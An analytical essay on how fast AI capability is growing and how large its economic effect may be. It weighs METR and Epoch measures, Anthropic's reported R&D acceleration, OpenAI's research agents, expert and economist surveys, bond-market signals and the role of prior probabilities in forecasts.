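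Each doubling of METR's 80% horizon has come with a rise of about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months. The two measures therefore agree fairly well, but neither is much of an independent check on the other because both depend heavily on tasks that computers can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

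The same progress looks like a straight line in ECI points and an exponential curve in hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a true unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same difference in temperature. If he's right, whether AI is improving exponentially depends partly on the choice of scale. Comparing rates over time on one scale is safer, but still assumes that a point or a doubling means the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

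### Anthropic's doubled pace

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers also looked for acceleration inside Anthropic. They studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

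Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including unreleased models affects this result, and Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see no change in pace apart from one jump at Claude Mythos.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, so if the pace doubled, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

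The 80% figure deserves less confidence than the doubling because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. It was willing to contradict Anthropic, and found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

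According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also gave two reasons why the doubling might be exaggerated. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if each answer were accurate, Anthropic's models wouldn't improve 12 times as fast, because experiments would still be a bottleneck. Clark says Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and the volume of code has increased sharply, so people spend more of their time checking it. Anthropic rated Claude as having "led"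 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings.

### OpenAI's records of real tasks

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish shorter tasks on their own. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's figures. We estimated the other two by fitting METR's curve to them, assuming that typical tasks in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

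| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough, especially in the last row, which extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. It suggests that the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents were completing longer tasks but still often failing at short ones.

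One likely reason is that success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and the agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. But staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2, although one specialist in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, said an agent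 had suggested important ideas.

### Tests outside the companies

METR has also tried to measure AI's research ability in dollars. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on an already fast version. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%. METR then estimated the budget at which each model and a person would achieve equal gains. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above them people gained more for the same money. GPT-6 Astra wasn't tested, so the current upper figure may be higher.

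The November update included research tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to debugging a program. It is also harder to train a model to do, because it takes much longer to find out whether the choice was good.

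### Has the loop begun?

Dario Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's Anthropic findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times as more data arrived.

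In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from the ECI are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

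The difference in length matters less than the slow growth. A factor of 33 is only five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, so real work would soon catch up if its horizon grew as fast. Naam's case that it isn't catching up depends on using the 80% level. That level makes sense for a firm that wants to hand over a job without supervising it. AI research can tolerate more failures when a computer can check the result, because a company can run ten attempts and keep the one that worked. For that kind of research the 50% horizon is more relevant, and at OpenAI it seems to have been growing quickly.

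Both sides can accept that AI is helping. They disagree mainly about whether the help compounds. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He adds that some of the company's gains came from catching up with competitors. A company can speed up for a while by adding money and people, without any self-sustaining loop. Even if METR's 80% is right, it describes one increase in pace. For a loop to sustain itself, the return to research described earlier must also stay high enough that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

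So far, the wider industry's figures look more like fast, steady growth than a feedback loop. METR's doubling time has been roughly constant since late 2024, and growth in the ECI has sped up slightly at most. Anthropic's internal scores are the exception, as they have accelerated. Other companies' unreleased models might show the same acceleration, in which case it will appear in public measures a few months late. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider them once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it has largely automated more than half of AI research. AI is roughly halfway to each threshold, according to METR's latest measurement and Anthropic's own rating.

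### From capability to the economy

METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because tasks that are easy to score differ from most professional work, as Narayanan and Kapoor said of the bar exam. An Anthropic model's record horizon in the spring wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over their work, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a post in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*. Cost is another obstacle. At $2,400 a working day, an employee's agents would cost about $600,000 a year. That may be worth paying for an AI researcher's agents, but few firms would pay it for an accountant's.

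AI could become very big even without improving itself, because the price of using it could fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that lasted for ten years, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost less than $1,000. Even if the best models stopped improving, firms could then afford to use today's best on almost anything, though any tasks that still needed people would remain bottlenecks.

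None of the measures here covers physical work. Anthropic could double its pace again without speeding up factory construction or clinical trials. Clark has made predictions that would test whether progress spreads beyond software. He expects a team of people and AI to make a Nobel-winning discovery by April 2027, and two-legged robots to be doing useful work alongside tradespeople a year later.

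## What surveys and market prices expect

The most direct evidence on how big people expect AI to be comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave, on average, 35% to level 8, where Silver put the internet, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Experts therefore saw an impact on the level of the internet as the most likely single outcome, but they thought AI was just as likely to end up above that level and only slightly less likely to end up below it.

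The panel's superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave similar answers. The table also includes the institute's figures from the summer of 2025, reported in *Introducing LEAP*.

| | Below level 8 | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |
| General public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

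These answers depend on both how much panelists expect AI to matter and how soon. Someone who expects AI to reach level 10 in the 2050s after a slow start could reasonably choose level 8 or lower for 2040. The answers may therefore understate how much panelists think AI will eventually matter.

The institute's example of level 8 is electricity. Mowshowitz's readers ranked electricity well above the internet, so some of the people who chose level 8 may expect AI to matter more than the internet. The institute's examples of level 9 include the Industrial Revolution, which Silver's own passage doesn't assign to a level.

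The experts who answered in both years gave an average level of 8.06 in 2026, about the level of the internet. Because the scale is logarithmic, averaging levels gives little weight to the biggest outcomes. If a level 8 effect counts as 1, level 9 as 10 and level 10 as 100, the experts' probabilities give an average effect of about 14, mostly from the 11% they put on level 10. That figure isn't a measurement, but it shows why someone who cares about extreme outcomes could read these answers as a forecast of something much bigger than the internet.

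Of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. A few weeks later, panelists also judged a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

### Who the panelists are

The institute wanted the kind of experts that policymakers would consult, and it recruited 339 of them (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It invited highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, randomly chosen staff at AI companies, researchers at think tanks, and people on Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. It also asked each invitee to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. The experts receive about $167 per survey and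 spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three.

Policy researchers are the largest group, but the institute weights the answers so that policy researchers, computer scientists, economists and industry staff each count for a quarter of the result. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so people with a direct interest in selling AI don't dominate the results.

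A different mix of these professions would probably give much the same answers. The institute compared every pair of groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 7.8% of the 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. A bias that all four groups share is harder to rule out, because people who think AI is a passing fad have little reason to build a career around it or to spend most of an hour every month forecasting it.

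### What changed in nine months

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Taken literally, these increases mean that superforecasters expected an effect about two and a half times as large as before, and experts one about 1.6 times as large.

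The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice rose from level 7 in 2025, the level of credit cards and social media, to level 8 in 2026. Most of the panel's movement was therefore up from lower levels toward level 8, "as big as the internet." Among people who answered twice, though, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

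### Dates for AGI and its relatives

The 2026 survey also covered AGI, using a demanding definition. The system has to be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

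The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. Including that chance gives roughly a 20% probability of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in about 2057.

The experts' 35% for level 9 or above by 2040 is higher than their roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the first figure is an average, which a few confident people can pull up, and the second comes from medians. But the two answers can also be consistent, because AI could transform science or warfare while falling short of good professionals in some office jobs, and under this definition a single such job is enough to rule out AGI. The panel's AGI date is therefore a poor guide to when its members expect AI to matter more than the internet.

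Other well-known forecasts give dates from 2028 to 2116 for events that sound similar.

The forecasting site Metaculus defines its "first general AI system" as a single system that can assemble a complicated model car, reach set scores on academic and programming questions, and pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. The definition doesn't require the system to be useful or cheap.

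The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In an early 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's newer time horizon data. This forecast covers one kind of work at a few companies. In November 2025, his median for strong AGI was 2030.

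In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when it would be possible to build machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), early 2026 | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coders | Mid-2028 |
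| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes all four tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts dates can't both be right. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet the researchers put the second event 69 years after the first. Slow adoption shouldn't explain this, because they were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Before the question about occupations, they were asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and asked to name a job that machines would take over especially late. Thinking about the hardest cases may have made them more cautious, while "every task" is easier to accept in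 the abstract.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. This gap is far larger than the three-year difference between LEAP's experts and superforecasters. The median for tasks had also been 2060 a year earlier, so it moved by 13 years during a year that included ChatGPT's release. These surveys are good evidence that AI researchers took full automation seriously in 2023, but weak evidence that it will happen in any particular decade.

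### A question that people misread

The 2025 LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and its report originally said that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But as titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the experts were actually estimating what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The two numbers can differ a good deal. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it even if it didn't. That expert should expect 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" on average.

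The institute corrected its report, but nobody knows how many panelists answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. According to titotal, two of the other 17 questions in the report also asked about percentages of the panel. If panelists read the Technological Richter Scale question that way too, some of the weight they gave level 10 was a forecast of their colleagues' opinions.

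Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus's median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. People who expected less progress than the slow scenario could not say so, which may have made the other two scenarios seem more moderate than they were.

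### What economists expect for growth

Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios to ask economists what AI would do to the American economy. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. AI has to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

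They also forecast annual growth in output per hour, the measure used earlier for the internet. These are their medians:

| | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid | Without assuming a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| By 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

If growth changes steadily between the two dates, output per hour after ten years is about 13% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, near the top of the range for an internet-sized technology. By 2050 it is nearly 50% higher, more than three times the top of that range. The economists' forecasts that assume no particular scenario put output per hour in 2050 only about 6% above the slow scenario, an internet-sized gain spread over 25 years. These comparisons leave out whatever AI contributes in the slow scenario.

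Forecasts of total GDP are lower than the rapid column might suggest, because economists expect fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast is for GDP to grow 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI experts. The experts also gave optimistic forecasts, which they thought growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding, and the median of these was 9.3%. That is far short of explosive growth, though a few individuals forecast more than 10%. Panelists in a later LEAP survey also expected rapid progress to double GDP growth in advanced economies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

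To explain their forecasts, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption of AI, followed by problems such as trade wars, an aging population and shortages of power and chips. Some said no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts put more weight on scientific breakthroughs, and some doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure.

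A modest growth rate doesn't rule out a level 9. Output per person in Britain grew by less than 2% a year during the Industrial Revolution. The revolution became so important because that growth continued for generations. Some of the apparent conflict between economists' growth rates and LEAP's Richter-scale answers may therefore arise because they measure different things.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147, or 3%, completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The final sample of 69 economists included just two from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous economists. Those in the sample were also younger, less cited and more likely to be European than the group invited. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but it can't account for any greater interest in AI among those who took part.

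### How accurate such forecasters have been

Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 people in 2022 and could score 38 of the questions by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But experts, and especially superforecasters, underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

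LEAP's record on capabilities looks similar so far. The median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will go from three hours to eight in less than six months.

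METR (2025) also reported a survey about AI speeding up AI research. The median expert gave a 20% chance that progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. That finding isn't directly comparable, because the survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, but it does make the superforecasters' 8% look low.

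These misses support earlier capability dates than the panel gives, but they don't justify raising every forecast of AI's impact. AI beat expectations on tests in 2022–25 while national productivity figures barely moved, so anyone who had raised their productivity forecasts because of the test scores would have been wrong. The record contains almost no evidence of how well these forecasters predict the size of a technology's effect, and nobody can score their 2040 answers before 2040.

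### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets offer a way to learn what people expect without asking them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI should raise interest rates whether investors expect it to go well or badly. If you expect to be very rich in thirty years, you have little reason to save for that time and good reason to borrow against it. If you expect to be dead, you also have little reason to save. Either way, borrowers have to offer more interest to persuade anyone to lend. In simplified form:

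real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of catastrophe

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly the value people get from extra money falls as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be about 31%.

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in early 2023, real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

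Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't certain of transformative AI, but weaker evidence that they give it only a small chance. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that in thirty years they will be dead or so rich that extra money hardly matters. Since a thirty-year bond's final payment would be worth almost nothing to them in that case, they will pay about 20% less for it. Spread over thirty years, that discount raises the interest rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by 2.4 points and a 90% chance by about 8.

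AI that mattered as much as the internet should also raise interest rates. If everyone expected it to add 0.8 points to growth for ten years, the formula would add 0.8 points to a ten-year rate but only about 0.3 to a thirty-year rate. The difference between short-term and long-term rates should therefore reflect how large an effect investors expect from AI, but many other things also move that difference by a few tenths of a point.

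The real yield on thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about 1.5% at the start of 2023 to about 2.5% in late 2025. If AI were the only cause, this one-point rise would imply roughly a 25% chance of one of the extreme outcomes. But large government deficits and the central bank's reduced bond holdings could also explain it. By contrast, long-term yields tended to fall around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, then stay lower for weeks. Under this theory, that would mean investors had become less optimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. However, there were few such releases, and other news moved bonds in the same weeks.

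### Objections to the interest-rate test

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the theory wrongly treats all economic growth as the same. Having more of the goods you already own makes an extra dollar less valuable to you, but new goods can make it more valuable. If you expected AI to produce an expensive treatment that would add fifty healthy years to your life, you might save more now to afford it. If enough people did this, their saving would push interest rates down.

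The theory also models all households as a single household with the average income. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the richest 10% of households to own 80% of US wealth by 2050. A worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and eliminate her job has good reason to save more, even if average income is about to rise sharply.

The argument about catastrophe is weaker than the one about growth. Few people would spend their pensions because of a 10% chance of extinction, since they would still need the money in the other 90% of cases. And if they think they can't do anything about extinction, they may plan only for the futures in which they survive.

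These beliefs are also hard to trade on. Most households can't borrow for thirty years at anything like the government's rate. A hedge fund can bet that long-term bonds will fall, but it profits only if other investors change their minds before its clients withdraw their money. If the catastrophe comes first, no one collects on the bet. Bond prices therefore mainly reflect the views of large institutions such as pension funds and insurers, many of which buy long bonds to match payments they have promised to make, whatever they think of AI. As a result, investors are likely to copy one another's pricing, and betting on a bold forecast is expensive. The lack of any sign of AI in bond prices is thus weaker evidence than it would be on a question that will be settled next year.

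### Share prices

Share prices suggest more optimism, but it's hard to tell from them whether investors expect AI to be as big as the internet or bigger. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. Investors also have to guess which companies will earn the profits, and the companies that gain most may not exist yet.

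In October 2025, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, became the first company worth $5 trillion. If its shareholders eventually want annual profits of 5% of that sum, it would have to earn $250 billion a year, or about 0.2% of world output. That is less than 3% of the $9.6 trillion a year that an internet-sized AI might add. So an investor who expects level 8 and nothing more could pay that price, and so could one who thinks AI will probably disappoint but sees a small chance of a much larger effect.

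## How the assumed size changes a timeline

The assumed size of AI's effect can change a forecast date in four ways. It can affect which event someone forecasts, how long they expect the effects to take once AI has the necessary abilities, how likely they think a big effect is before they look at the evidence, and who they think has the burden of proof. So people who agree about what AI will be able to do, and when, can still give very different dates.

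### Which event gets a date

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ada and Ben, both think that one AI system will pass all four of Metaculus's tests for general AI in about 2032. Ada expects AI to matter about as much as the internet, while Ben expects it to matter as much as the industrial revolution. When asked when transformative AI will arrive, Ben says 2036 and Ada says never. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explicitly allows Ada's answer.

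A survey summary that leaves out people who answered "never" makes timelines look shorter. Suppose six people answer 2032, 2034, 2036, 2040, 2045 and 2060, and four more answer "never". The median of the six dates is 2038. If we count "never" as later than any date, the median of all ten answers is halfway between 2045 and 2060, which is 14.5 years later.

Ada might also misunderstand "transformative" to mean internet-sized. She could then answer 2036 too, and nobody would notice that she and Ben were forecasting events one level apart on the Technological Richter Scale.

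### From ability to effect

Now suppose that Ada and Ben both give a 60% chance to AGI by 2035. Ben thinks that if it arrives, there is a 90% chance of level 9 effects within five years. Ada puts that chance at 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the calculation applies to any forecast of this kind:

chance of AGI by 2035 with level 9 effects within five years = chance of AGI by 2035 × chance that the effects follow within five years

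Ben's answer is 54% and Ada's is 12%, so Ben's median date for level 9 effects is 2040 at the latest, while Ada may not have one.

Someone could also give the same 20% as Ada for a different reason. Carla thinks AGI's effects will almost certainly reach level 9 but will probably take decades to get there. She gives a 20% chance that they reach it within five years and a 90% chance that they do within 35.

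| | AGI by 2035, level 9 within 5 years | AGI by 2035, level 9 within 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ben: large and fast | 54% | 54% |
| Carla: large but slow | 12% | 54% |
| Ada: internet-sized | 12% | 12% |

A survey that asked only about the first five years couldn't tell Ada from Carla.

Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* takes a position like Carla's. Its author says some readers take him for an AI skeptic because he thinks predictions of massive change in the next few years are unrealistic. But he sees a strong case for level 10 AI within 50 years. He thinks AI could become the first technology more adaptable than people, able to learn a new job faster than a displaced worker could.

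He also describes how AI might avoid the usual delays. In his scenario, 10,000 robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and build enough new robots to double their number every year, then every six months after 2065. By 2075 there are ten trillion of them, and building them has required no permits. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were two years throughout, there would be only about ten million robots in 2075. But the scenario shows why people who expect AI to be extremely powerful have a reason to expect shorter delays as well.

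*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a disagreement of this kind. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the skeptics. But when they estimated the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

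Some skeptics said that AI would need physical as well as cognitive abilities, or that many uncommon tasks would still require people. Rosenberg and colleagues say more research is needed to explain the gap. The groups were small, and the event is hard to define. One commenter asked whether it would include a world where people follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent their interests.

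The economic forecasts discussed earlier show a milder version of the same gap. Karger and colleagues report that the median respondent in each of five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. A low growth forecast therefore doesn't imply a late date for AGI.

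### The starting probability

Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, Ada gives a 10% chance to AI mattering more than the internet and Ben gives 60%. Then an AI system completes a month-long software project. Both think this was twice as likely to happen if AI will matter more than the internet as if it won't. Bayes' rule tells them how to update:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

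Ada's odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. Ben's rise from 3:2 to 3:1, or 75%. They agree on what the evidence means, but the gap between their probabilities grows from 50 percentage points to 57.

This affects their dates too. If both think a larger-than-internet effect has an 80% chance of appearing by 2040, provided it happens at all, Ben now puts the overall chance of seeing it by then at 60% and Ada at about 15%. Ada would need four independent pieces of evidence of this strength to raise her probability that it ever happens above 60%, where Ben started. METR's time horizon and Epoch's index, for example, overlap too much to count as two pieces. If Ada treated a rise in each as separate evidence, her probability would reach 31%, when perhaps it should still be close to 18%.

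People can discuss a question at length and still keep their starting assumptions. The skeptics studied by Rosenberg and colleagues tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Over eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

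*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger tournament, in which four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. Both projects were about catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence about disputes over economic size. But an assumption that the world changes slowly would affect forecasts of both catastrophe and economic size.

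### Who has to prove it

People who expect AI to transform the world often hear that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes this argument about the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, so his demand amounts to Ada's calculation with a lower starting probability. To reach 50%, someone who starts at 20% needs evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at one in a thousand needs evidence about a thousand times as likely.

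Thorstad starts low because very fast growth seldom lasts. A famous 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. He compares this with a model by Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. The comparison is a good reason to distrust predictions of level 10, but a weaker reason to distrust predictions of level 9, which doesn't require intelligence to keep growing like that. Thorstad says that weaker economic claims are highly contentious but deserve serious consideration.

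Karnofsky agrees that "too wild" is a reasonable first reaction, and says it was his own. He thinks people who call a claim too wild usually mean that some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. If a founder says their startup will be the next Google, for example, you can point to all the startups that weren't. So he looks for simple comparisons that make transformative AI look unlikely, and works out how unlikely each one makes it.

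Karnofsky gives a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. But humanity may have thousands of centuries in all, so any one of them is unlikely to be the most important. He replies that this century is unusual even before we consider AI, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before them. By his own rough calculation, that still leaves a starting probability of about one in a thousand. His estimate is over a hundred times higher, so he needs much more evidence to support it.

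Another comparison is with the record of AI research. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, published a report that estimated the chance of AGI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded. Its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

Laplace's rule, used earlier for past technologies, shows why these figures aren't tiny. By 2021, people had been trying to build AGI for 65 years without success, so the rule gives a 66/67 chance of failing in the next year. The chance of failing for 15 more years is 66/81, which leaves a 19% chance of success by 2036, just above the report's range of 1% to 18%. Someone who thinks AGI might take thousands of years should choose a lower number, but 65 years of failure doesn't justify one close to zero.

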